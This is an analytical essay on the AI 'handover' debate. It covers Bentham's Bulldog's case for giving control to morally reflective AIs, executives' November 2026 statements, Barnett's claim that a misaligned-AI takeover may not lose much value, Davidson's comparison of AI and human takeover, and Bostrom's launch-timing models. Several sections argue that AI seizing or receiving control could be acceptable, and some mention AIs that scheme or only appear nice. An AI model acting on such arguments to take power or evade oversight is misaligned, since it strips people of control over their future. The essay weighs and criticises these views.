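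Another argument is that an AI may be good at persuasion without being good at moral philosophy. Some versions of ChatGPT have already convinced people to campaign for AI rights, so an AI persuading us to step aside would not show that we should.

### Handing over to the right AI

Most people in AI who talk about a "handover" mean that AI would make the major decisions, and they expect humans to survive it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post published that June in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. The post separates the question of whether we should hand over at all from the question of which AIs should receive control. Someone could oppose any handover and still think that the choice of AI matters enormously if one is going to happen.

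Bentham's Bulldog answers yes to the first question because AI could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and could make decisions fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. On the second, the post favors AIs that reflect on moral questions and change their values for good reasons, instead of preserving the morals of the 21st century. Before the handover, people should have strong evidence that the AIs:

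- are not secretly scheming
- are good at philosophy
- are willing to keep revising their values
- have stable preferences
- are vastly more intelligent than humans
- have made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company

The case depends on a very demanding view of what a good future is. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world nobody steers by any particular values would have less than 10% of that, or under 1% of the best. Bentham's Bulldog argues that human control probably leads to the unsteered world. If so, a handover to AI with a 1% chance of producing the best world would be better than human control, even if the other 99% of cases were worth nothing. But for someone who thinks a comfortable human future has 90% of the possible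 value, the handover would need a more than 90% chance of success.

One objection is that a handover takes away people's right to govern themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds will probably be digital, and that humans who stay in charge might ignore the interests of these minds, which could outnumber living humans by billions to one. The post also suggests that humans could keep the solar system while AI decides what to do with the rest of the universe. That might satisfy many people who care most about their own kind. However, once AI holds nearly all the power, it is hard to see who could enforce the agreement. Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handover to be reversible through a legal process, but that process would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

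Bentham's Bulldog argues that some kind of handover is probably inevitable in the very long run, because competition will favor anyone who lets AI decide. If so, it makes sense to focus on which AIs receive control. But competition could also influence that choice. A company that uses a ruthless AI to maximize profits might outcompete one whose AI stops to reflect on ethics. Bentham's Bulldog therefore has to show that people cannot prevent a handover but can choose who benefits from it. The proposals for doing this include regulation and an international AI project, either of which might also delay the handover.

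Alexander has since endorsed a version of this idea. In a recent essay that Teslo quotes, he says that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish full alignment, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Williams adds that the idea is extremely unpopular with the general public.

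### The November 2026 exchange

On November 25, 2026, this argument became a public dispute between AI companies. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees favored handing authority to superintelligent AI, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded the same day, and Newsweek covered his reply in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

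| Speaker | What they said | Which claim it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Some Anthropic employees, according to Mills's sources | Humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI | Likely, and good |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" | Bad |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | People should have "agency over the future", and a gradual handover is a "terrible idea" | Bad |
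| Dean Ball, OpenAI | The expectation of a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, but only some people there think it is good | Reports that others think it likely, and sometimes good |
| Elon Musk | Once superintelligence arrives, humans will be "like pet Labradors" | Likely |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | It is "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to "surrender human free will", and AI should answer to democratic processes | Bad |

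Musk's remark is a forecast, so it doesn't show whether he welcomes the result. But Teslo reports that he has also called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer. Teslo thinks he has come to accept the idea he once argued with Page about.

Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that automating work such as driving or designing a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, including its use to develop more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

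Amodei's earlier statements are harder to classify. He told the *New York Times* in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will really want to turn decisions over to AI. His 2024 essay suggests a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, which looks a lot like governing. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that Amodei's reply didn't address his previous remarks. Mowshowitz thinks the reply matches Amodei's public record. Williams doesn't believe Amodei, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

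If Amodei means what he says, he disagrees with Bentham's Bulldog about values. He says society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because of the decisions it leads to. Proof that AI governs better than people would strengthen the case for handing government over to AI if that view is right, but not if Amodei's is.

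Amodei's dispute with Wang and Altman is much narrower, since all three say that handing society over to AI would be bad. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei.

That leaves the question of whether people can build superintelligence and stay in charge of it. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wants to use AI to monitor and control other AI. According to Mowshowitz, Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the current path, and his plan needs a limit on the pace of progress that he doesn't know a good way to set. Mowshowitz considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, executives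 who think a handover is a terrible idea have a reason to stop building superintelligent AI.

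## Would a future run by misaligned AI be worth less?

Matthew Barnett, one of the writers Kulveit criticizes, doubts that a misaligned AI successor would be a disaster, an assumption that even someone who would welcome a carefully chosen successor may make. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he concludes that for a total utilitarian the value of alignment work is very uncertain and may be close to zero. In a later forum post, he argues that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a preference for the human species that utilitarianism doesn't provide.

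The argument is about badness, so it applies however likely an AI takeover is. It has three premises:

1. The usual case for making existential risk an overriding priority rests on the enormous value that the long-term future could hold.
2. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave that future empty, but AI systems that killed or disempowered everyone could go on to build a civilization of their own.
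3. Those AI systems may well be conscious and have preferences, and from an impartial point of view it is as good to satisfy their preferences as ours.

If all three are true, a total utilitarian can't assume that an AI takeover would destroy most of the future's value. Anyone who wants to delay AI to prevent a takeover needs either evidence that the AI civilization would be worse or a different moral reason. Barnett accepts that there could be evidence, for example, that misaligned AIs would feel nothing or would cause immense suffering, but he complains that people who call for delay rarely provide it.

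### The expected loss

Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20%. Let r be the value of the future after a takeover, as a share of the value of a future that humans lead. Then

expected loss = 20% × (1 − r)

| Value of the takeover future (r) | Expected loss, as a share of the human-led future's value |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 2% |
| 110% | −2% |

The expected loss in the first row is ten times that in the third, though the probability of a takeover is the same. In the last row, a takeover would be an improvement by total utilitarian standards. The value of r can also be negative. If a takeover led to so much suffering that the future was as bad as a human-led one would be good, r would be −100% and the expected loss would be 40%.

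Nobody knows what r is, so a total utilitarian has to use its average. If the four rows of the table are equally likely, r averages 62.5% and the expected loss is 7.5%. Uncertainty about r therefore doesn't eliminate the loss by itself. Barnett also needs the good possibilities to balance the bad ones, so that r averages about 100%.

For a total utilitarian, an r slightly below 100% would be enough to justify delaying AI. Greenblatt estimates that speeding up AI by a year would increase the cosmic resources available by only one part in ten billion. Suppose a year's delay reduces the future's value by that fraction and lowers the chance of takeover by 0.1 percentage points. If r is 90%, the lower chance of takeover adds 0.1% × 10% = 0.01% of the future's value, a million times what the lost year takes away. If r is 110%, it subtracts 0.01% instead.

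Whether to delay therefore depends mainly on whether r averages more or less than 100%, and much less on how far from 100% it is. Barnett thinks we can't tell whether it is more or less. When a commenter told him that erring on the side of delay was prudent, he replied that the same reasoning could support speeding up, because delay might entrench human values worse than those AIs would have. He recommends suspending judgment about the far future.

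### Empty and populated futures

The first premise describes only some of the people who worry about AI. Bostrom wrote that utilitarians could simplify their goal to "Minimize existential risk!", and Barnett has that argument in mind. But Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing catastrophes doesn't rely on the far future, and one commenter on the later post prefers to argue from common sense that human extinction would be really bad. Barnett himself says he is describing a common line of reasoning that not everyone who favors delay accepts.

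His contrast with asteroids matters when comparing existential risks. If r is 90%, preventing one percentage point of risk from an asteroid that would permanently end civilization would be worth ten times as much as preventing one percentage point of risk from an AI takeover. The critics of Ord's book would then be wrong to think that AI has a similar downside to other existential risks, and that the probabilities of these risks are a fair guide to the value of removing them.

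However, an AI catastrophe doesn't have to leave a civilization behind. One reader imagined a fairly weak language model, connected to a military's nuclear decision-making, that could help kill millions or billions of people but couldn't run anything afterwards. Another pointed out that many people who fear misaligned AI picture a single system relentlessly pursuing one goal, and wouldn't call the result a civilization. If they are right, the AI future is populated only in the sense that this system is still active.

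### Whether misaligned AIs would be conscious

For a hedonistic utilitarian, who cares about pleasure and suffering, an AI civilization has value only if its members can feel. Barnett thinks they probably could. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it is unlikely to be rare. He adds that, according to most theories, consciousness depends on how a mind processes information, which a machine could replicate, rather than on anything special to biology.

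An AI with strange goals could still enjoy achieving them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, warned that our successors might resemble an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe to maximize profit. Barnett answers that people get satisfaction from goals that look arbitrary, such as owning a luxury watch, so an AI might get it from making paperclips. He also doubts that AI goals will be so strange, because developers train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, and even a misaligned system will probably share many human ideas about what is valuable.

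The octopus is better evidence about animals than about AI. Animals have to learn and act with the same brain, and a commenter who debated this with Barnett suggested that pleasure and pain might have evolved to make that possible. Developers usually train an AI system first and run it afterwards, so it may not need pleasure or pain. The commenter gave about a 20% chance that something like this is right, and called the number very made-up. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, whom Qureshi and Wiblin interviewed, describes two other possibilities. An AI might have conscious experiences that never feel good or bad, or it might be a sophisticated agent with no conscious experience at all.

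Barnett defends the premise a second way in *A reflection on the posts I have written*, where he names two views on which AI preferences could matter even if AI minds don't work like biological ones. Functionalism holds that a mental state depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. Preference utilitarianism holds that it is good for a being to get what it wants, and on some versions the being needn't be conscious. A reader who accepts both will find the third premise easy to believe. Others may doubt that a machine's goals count as preferences in any morally relevant sense, and no experiment could settle the disagreement.

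Barnett considers an opponent who thinks misaligned AIs are only 70% likely to be conscious, while humans certainly are. If a future without consciousness is worth nothing, futures with conscious AIs must be worth on average about 143% as much as the human-led future for r to average 100% (70% × 143% ≈ 100%). Barnett thinks they might be worth that much, since developers could design AI minds to fit more valuable experience into the same amount of matter and energy.

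He also replies, without relying on such high numbers, that a human-led future would probably contain a huge number of AI systems too. If the people in charge built them for economic reasons, they would use whichever kind was cheapest, conscious or not, just as a misaligned AI would. Doubts about machine consciousness would then be a reason to value both futures less. This reply is weaker if humans would check which machines were conscious, or would fill part of the universe with digital copies of human minds.

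### Value by accident or on purpose

Barnett doesn't expect humans to do much to fill the universe with happy beings. Few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly create other conscious creatures to use them, as they do with farm animals. Many want to keep nature as it is, even though wild animals suffer. If alignment succeeds, he expects humans to spend most of their resources on their own comfort. Misaligned AIs might have fewer of these habits and could produce more well-being than we would.

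Greenblatt thinks this mostly misses the point. He expects almost all the value in the future to come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it, after long reflection and with much better advice than anyone has now, and very little to come from ordinary economic activity. Even a minority of altruists could have a large effect, because most people might compete for status through things like land on Earth or the most attractive stars, which would let altruists buy vast amounts of computing power cheaply.

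A made-up example shows that r can depend almost entirely on the share of resources each civilization deliberately uses to create good lives. Suppose resources used this way are worth 100 times as much as resources spent on anything else. If humans use 10% of their resources this way, their future is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9. If a misaligned AI civilization uses none, its future is worth 1 and r is about 9%. If it uses 12%, its future is worth 12.9 and r is about 118%.

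The AIs' idea of a good life would also have to be similar to ours. Greenblatt guesses that two parties who both wanted to create good experiences could easily differ a hundredfold in how much they achieved by each other's standards. In the example, if an AI civilization devoted 10% of its resources to a mistaken idea of a good life, the effort would add no value and r would be 9% again. He expects thoughtful humans to reach conclusions fairly close to his own. He thinks AIs are less likely to, because current training might give them complicated and slightly broken values.

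Barnett replied that selfish happiness counts as much as any other. If an AI gives itself an intensely good experience, that is worth as much to a utilitarian as if the AI had created another AI and made it happy. This is fair, but it doesn't show that selfish beings would create as many good experiences as unselfish ones. For example, ten billion people who only wanted to enjoy themselves would leave most of the universe unused.

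Another commenter offered a small model of why human control might be better. Suppose human moral ideas could produce a million different values, and yours is one of them. Humanity holds 1,000 of these, including yours, and gives them equal weight. An aligned AI therefore gives yours a weight of 1 in 1,000. A misaligned AI holds S values drawn at random from the million and also gives them equal weight, so the weight you should expect it to give yours is

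S/1,000,000 × 1/S = 1/1,000,000

or a thousandth as much. The commenter's general point is that, other things being equal, anyone who cares about a value should prefer to keep it instead of rolling the dice again.

Barnett denies that a misaligned AI's values would be random. He thinks that creating lots of good experiences is a simple goal, which many kinds of conscious beings might come to share. The commenter thinks that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and sees no particular reason to expect empathy in a misaligned AI.

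They were using "unaligned" differently. Barnett meant the AI that companies would build without much alignment research. He assumed they would still train it to behave in kind and humanlike ways. The commenter said they might well agree with him about such an AI, but would call that fairly successful alignment.

That removes some of the disagreement but also makes Barnett's conclusion less relevant to takeover. An AI that violently seizes control is not a typical product of such training, and a reader of the later post expected such an AI to be among the less worthy successors. Greenblatt likewise asks how training would affect the preferences of AIs that go on to seize power. So r in the table should be an average over AIs that take over, which could be much lower than the average over all AIs that companies might build.

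### Future generations and the option to wait

Barnett's main answer to people who prefer human values is that everyone now alive will die and be replaced by a new generation with somewhat different values. Utilitarianism, for example, hardly existed as a movement five hundred years ago. He asks why being replaced by AIs is so much worse if we can accept being replaced by people whose values we can't predict. He suggests changing "human values" to "North American values" in the usual arguments to see whether they still sound impartial.

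The economist Robin Hanson makes a related accusation, that people worried about AI treat it as alien and want too much control over the values that steer the future. Joe Carlsmith finds parts of this unconvincing but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort.

Barnett's comparison shows that a change in values isn't automatically a catastrophe. But people would object to some human successors too. One commenter would be very unhappy with a future generation that saw glory only in war and enslaved its enemies, but thought this was less likely than bad values in AI. Parents and children share a biology and usually a culture, and people have seen many generations replace the last but have never seen an AI civilization replace a human one. Barnett calls this appeal to past experience reasonable but still thinks the two kinds of change are roughly similar.

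Another reply is that a total utilitarian who can't estimate r should keep humans in charge for now, as should someone who is unsure whether a successor would be conscious, because humans could still hand over control later, whereas a takeover would probably be permanent. Barnett objects that this assumes humans would make the choice well. Keeping the option open has value to a utilitarian only if the people in control would act on utilitarian reasons.

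Even a small chance that humans would later hand over to a better AI gives staying in control some option value. Suppose an AI future is equally likely to be worth 50% or 150% of a human-led one, so that r averages 100% and a total utilitarian is indifferent between them. If humans stay in control and find out which it is, there might be a 10% chance that they would hand over if the AI future is better. Staying in control would then be worth 100% + (50% × 10% × 50%) = 102.5%. Barnett could reply that humans might also make a bad handover, or destroy themselves while they waited. Greenblatt argues that if Barnett's low opinion of human altruism is right, both futures waste most of their potential, and people should campaign for humanity to hand most of its resources to a carefully designed AI successor.

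### The people who would die

Barnett agrees that a takeover that killed everyone would be terrible for the people alive at the time. On Greenblatt's estimate that about half of humanity would die in a takeover, a 20% chance of takeover means

20% × 50% × 8 billion = 800 million expected deaths

This number is the same in every row of the table, including the last. For a strict total utilitarian, these deaths are a tiny part of what is at stake, but on most other moral views they are a very large loss. On these views, a wonderful AI civilization wouldn't make it acceptable to kill people to make room for it.

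Barnett's conclusions about priorities therefore depend on the moral view, as he sets out in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*.

| What matters most | Value of alignment work | Value of delaying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the universe with happy beings | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Unclear |
| The survival of the human species | Clearly positive | Clearly positive if AI threatens the species |
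| People alive now or in the near future | Clearly positive | Probably negative unless the risk is high |

He finds the first and third views the most convincing, so he supports useful alignment work but not a pause. The entry for delay in the last row depends on the lives that advanced medicine might save, an argument that Bostrom has developed at length. It also depends on how likely the risk is, and Barnett admits elsewhere that his case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low. But he thinks that, whatever the risk, it is wrong to claim that future people matter so much that they outweigh everyone alive today.

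He rejects the middle view because it discriminates by species, and he doubts that many people really hold it. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to choose the first, although it ends humanity.

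People probably would choose the first future, but it is also far better for everyone alive, so their choice is weak evidence of how much they care about humanity's survival. A commenter mentioned a better test, the film *Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody has to die early in that scenario, yet most people find it deeply depressing. The same commenter argued that a preference utilitarian should count this wish for humanity to continue, because living people have it, while AIs that nobody creates have no wishes to disappoint. Barnett agrees that people have the wish but thinks it is usually not much stronger than their wish to stay alive.

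### AI takeover or human takeover

The discussion so far has compared an AI takeover with a future that humanity leads together. But preventing an AI takeover could instead leave one person or a small group in charge of the world, with obedient AI systems. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which Tom Davidson first posted under his own name, compares the two outcomes and leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad.

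Davidson starts by comparing the average human with the average AI. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers can watch an AI system constantly during training and reward it for being kind and honest. He thinks today's models are nicer and more patient than most people.

However, the comparison should be between the humans and AIs that would seize power, rather than between the average human and the average AI. Davidson accepts that an AI takeover would mean alignment had failed badly. But developers try both to give an AI good values and to make it accept human control, and they might succeed only at the first. Such an AI would take over and then do mostly good things. A human who seized the world would probably be unusually narcissistic or ruthless, and might be sadistic or vengeful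 in ways that nobody would train an AI to be. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler who listened to AI advice could avoid them too.

Several of his own points weaken the case. Most people like friendship, games and love, whereas AI values could be far stranger. A tyrant with complete security and limitless wealth might have little reason to be cruel. Developers also increasingly train AI on automated tasks such as programming, which reward it for getting things done and not for being kind. An AI motivated mainly by getting things done might use the universe for something nearly worthless to us. The evidence from today's models is also limited, because training rewards an AI for appearing nice, and an AI that only appeared nice would look much the same as one that really was.

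If Davidson is right, priorities can change without any change in the probabilities. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an AI takeover is 10% and the chance of a human takeover is 5%. If the essay changes their mind only about how good each future would be, they may still have reason to change which takeover they prioritize preventing.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value left after an AI takeover | 10% | 50% |
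| Value left after a human takeover | 50% | 30% |
| Expected loss from AI takeover | 9% | 5% |
| Expected loss from human takeover | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Gain from removing one percentage point of AI takeover risk | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Gain from removing one percentage point of human takeover risk | 0.5% | 0.7% |

AI takeover is still the larger danger overall, but removing a percentage point of human takeover risk now does more good than removing a point of AI takeover risk. If both risks are equally easy to reduce, the next dollar should go to preventing human takeover. The AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit also wanted to shift resources in that direction, but the survey had no question about whether they thought a human takeover would be worse or only that fewer people were working to prevent it.

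Some projects reduce one risk but increase the other. For instance, a technique that makes AI systems obey whoever controls them might lower the probability of AI takeover by one percentage point and raise the probability of human takeover by the same amount. Before reading the essay, this person would think the technique gained 0.4% of the future's value, and afterwards they would think it lost 0.2%.

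Someone with a person-affecting view might still think rule by an AI would be worse than rule by a human. An AI might have no use for us, while a human ruler would probably want some other people around, even if Davidson is right that a few such rulers might not care whether humanity died out.

Effort can also change r. Davidson suggests training coding AIs in a simulated company, where they deal with colleagues and customers, and evaluators sometimes check whether they behaved well. He thinks this could make a takeover less likely and also make the future better if one happened anyway. With a 20% chance of takeover, raising r from 50% to 60% gains 2% of the future's value, as much as cutting the chance of takeover to 16% would with r at 50%. Greenblatt thinks that influencing the preferences of AIs that might seize power would be very valuable even if Barnett is right. But he thinks keeping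 humans in control would be more valuable, because humans could create AIs with the right preferences later.

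## Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

Barnett's case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom works out how far a similar case holds when the risk is high, counting only what happens to people who are alive today. He objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. He instead compares humanity to a heart patient considering an operation that might kill them but could give them many more healthy years.

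Bostrom's argument is about how bad a catastrophe would be, and he doesn't argue that one is unlikely. If only people alive now count, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them on average, while a successful AI launch might give each of them more than a thousand.

### Where the 97% comes from

Let p be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Let L₀ be the average number of years people have left without it, and L₁ the number they would have if the launch succeeded. Launching now, as opposed to never, raises life expectancy when

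(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀

which rearranges to

p < 1 − L₀/L₁

For L₀, Bostrom takes a global life expectancy of about 73, subtracts a median age of a little over 30, and rounds to 40 years. For L₁, he assumes that superintelligent medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. The threshold is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

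The result depends heavily on L₁. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, L₁ would be 60 years and the threshold would be 33%. L₁ is an average over everyone alive, so if only one person in ten received the treatment, L₁ would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%. One reader suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might get it, which would lower the threshold to about 1 in 80,000.

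The p in this formula is the chance of extinction, not of an AI takeover. Bostrom notes that people might survive a takeover, so the acceptable chance of one could be higher, perhaps 100%. If half of humanity would survive, as Greenblatt estimates, then even a takeover that was sure to happen would raise average life expectancy if the survivors lived more than another 80 years.

### How long to wait

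Humanity could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next model assumes that this research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Meanwhile, people keep dying at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. His equations imply that it is worth waiting a little longer as long as

yearly fall in risk > 2.5% × (1 − p) − 0.07%

The first term on the right is the loss from waiting. Each year 2.5% of people die, but they miss out on a long life only if the launch would have succeeded. The small second term accounts for the ordinary life that waiting gives everyone before they face the risk of the launch.

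Tractability matters here because, at a 50% risk, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work lowers the risk by at least 1.2 percentage points a year. The delays in this table come from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk if launched today | Yearly fall needed to justify waiting | Best delay if risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 points | None | None | 8 months |
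| 20% | 1.9 points | None | 8 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.2 points | None | 9.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 0.4 points | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages at the top are shares of the remaining risk, so a 50% risk that falls 10% a year drops to 45% after one year. After 9.4 years it is about 19%, and further progress is too slow to justify the deaths that would occur during a longer wait. The best delay is short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often zero when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves so little. At a 50% risk, the best delay can range from zero to more than nine years, depending only on how much safety research achieves.

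The model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is just under 0.8% of humanity a year, less than a third of the model's 2.5%. Most people alive today are not old, so most of their deaths are decades away, but the model assumes a constant death rate, which moves many of those deaths into the next few years. At the real rate, a 50% risk would have to fall by only about 0.3 percentage points a year to justify waiting. If the risk fell by 1% of its value each year, it would drop by half a percentage point in the first year, which would be enough to justify waiting instead of launching at once.

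### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. The delays below are his, and the thresholds for launching immediately or never launching follow from his assumptions.

| Model | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best delay, 50% risk falling 10% a year | Best delay, 50% risk falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | None |
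| Plus a 3% yearly discount | 44% | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years | None |
| Plus diminishing value of extra life | 61% | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

First, people may care less about years that are further away. With a 3% discount rate, a year of life a century from now counts only about 5% as much as a year now. The 40 years people already expect are then worth about 18, and the 1,400 years are worth only 33. Discounting therefore lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%, so the 97% figure depends on valuing a year centuries from now as much as next year.

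Superintelligence might also make life better. If life after the launch is twice as good, the long life is worth 65 instead of 33 and the threshold rises to 72%. But even if life after the launch were infinitely good, waiting would still be worthwhile at any risk above 34% if the risk were falling by 10% a year, because waiting would improve the chance of reaching that life.

A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best delay before launch. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after the launch is no better than life now. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

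Finally, Bostrom accounts for people's caution about gambling with their lives. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, though on average they would get the same number of years as by not playing. Bostrom assumes that each extra year adds less value than the one before, at a rate taken from studies in health economics. With this mild degree of caution, doubling a person's remaining years makes them about 1.7 times as valuable, so the person would need a 60% chance of winning to accept the bet.

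### Giving priority to the worse off

The best launch date differs from person to person. In the model that counts only years of life, with a 50% risk falling 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 8 years should want an immediate launch, while someone who expects another 60 should want to wait almost 13 years. The poor and the sick also have less to lose if things go wrong. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worst off, would therefore favor an earlier launch, though Bostrom doesn't estimate how much earlier.

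Bostrom considers one view that favors a much later launch. On this "full cup" view, as he calls it, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The young therefore have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the old have little to gain from a successful one. He thinks this view is attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, more than two thirds of the hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

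### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety researchers to make their fastest progress just after AGI becomes possible, when they can test the actual system and use it in their work. He therefore separates the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause before full deployment. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and at 25% a year for the year after that. The rate then slows to 5 or 10% a year, and eventually to 2%.

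Suppose AGI is five years away, safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year until then, and launching today would carry a 50% risk. The best pause is 1.3 years, exactly as long as the two fast stages. If someone could also speed up development, the best plan would be to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%, but the launch would come five years earlier. In this model, a person alive today has about a 72% chance of living to see a successful launch if development is sped up and 68% if it isn't.

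Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before deploying it. His calculation assumes that rushing to AGI wouldn't reduce how much researchers learn during the pause. It also uses the high death rate. At the real rate of 0.8% a year, the slow plan does better, by about 76% to 73%, though discounting shifts the result back towards the fast plan.

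Bostrom also considers tests that show how dangerous a system is. With such tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the results are good and keep working if they aren't, rather than fix a launch date in advance. This only helps if the people in charge would hold back a system that failed.

Medical progress without superintelligence would reduce the harm of waiting. If death rates fell to the level that gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years as soon as AGI became possible, the best pause in the example would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow so far, but that AI might speed it up before reaching superintelligence. He considers this possibility another reason to pause as late as possible.

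Nobody can simply choose a launch date. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause might drive AI development into secret or military projects, let computing power build up for a sudden leap, or become permanent. In the mildest kind of pause, the leading company uses its lead for safety work, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. These are also claims about tractability. The models assume that each year of delay makes AI safer, but a real pause could pass without lowering the risk, or could even raise it.

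### Counting future people

Bostrom leaves future generations out of his analysis. He says that existential risk becomes a central concern from an impersonal perspective, which does count them. In his preface to the forum version, he writes that he had planned to analyze this perspective too, but that the work "might never get done". He also sets aside subjects he calls arcane, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He concludes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

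Future people are easy to add to the simple model. Let F be the value of all their lives, measured in years per person alive today. A successful launch is then worth L₁ + F and never launching is worth L₀ + F, so the threshold becomes

p < (L₁ − L₀) / (L₁ + F)

Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years with ten billion people alive at a time. That comes to 1.25 million years of future life for each person now alive.

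| Weight on a future person's year | F | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 1,250 | 51% |
| 1% | 12,500 | 10% |
| 100% | 1.25 million | 0.1% |

Giving future people only 1% of the weight of living people cuts the threshold from 97% to 10%. The calculation assumes that humanity's future is secure without superintelligence, which Bostrom would dispute. If humanity had a 20% chance of losing that future without superintelligence, and a successful launch removed the danger, the threshold at the same 1% weight would be 28%.

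Counting future people also greatly weakens the case against waiting, because they lose almost nothing from delay unless humanity dies out in the meantime. If the only aim is for humanity to survive, the risk of waiting is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, not the yearly death rate. Assuming that chance is 0.1%, a 50% AI risk that falls by 10% a year would justify a delay of about 38 years, until the AI risk was below 1%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

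Another reader tested a smaller change. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, launching after eight months maximizes the life expectancy of people alive today, at 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, leaving about 1,000 years, they could wait 11 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

### Objections and Bostrom's replies

A footnote in the paper says that p could also stand for the share of people who die, not just the chance that everyone dies. A reader pointed out that the simple model would then support killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% very long lives, as long as the average lifespan rose slightly. The reader added that Bostrom's gamble is even worse than that for anyone who cares at all about future generations, since the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

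Bostrom replied that the model only shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis. He also suggested that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. Both replies are reasonable, but in making them he concedes that a rise in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

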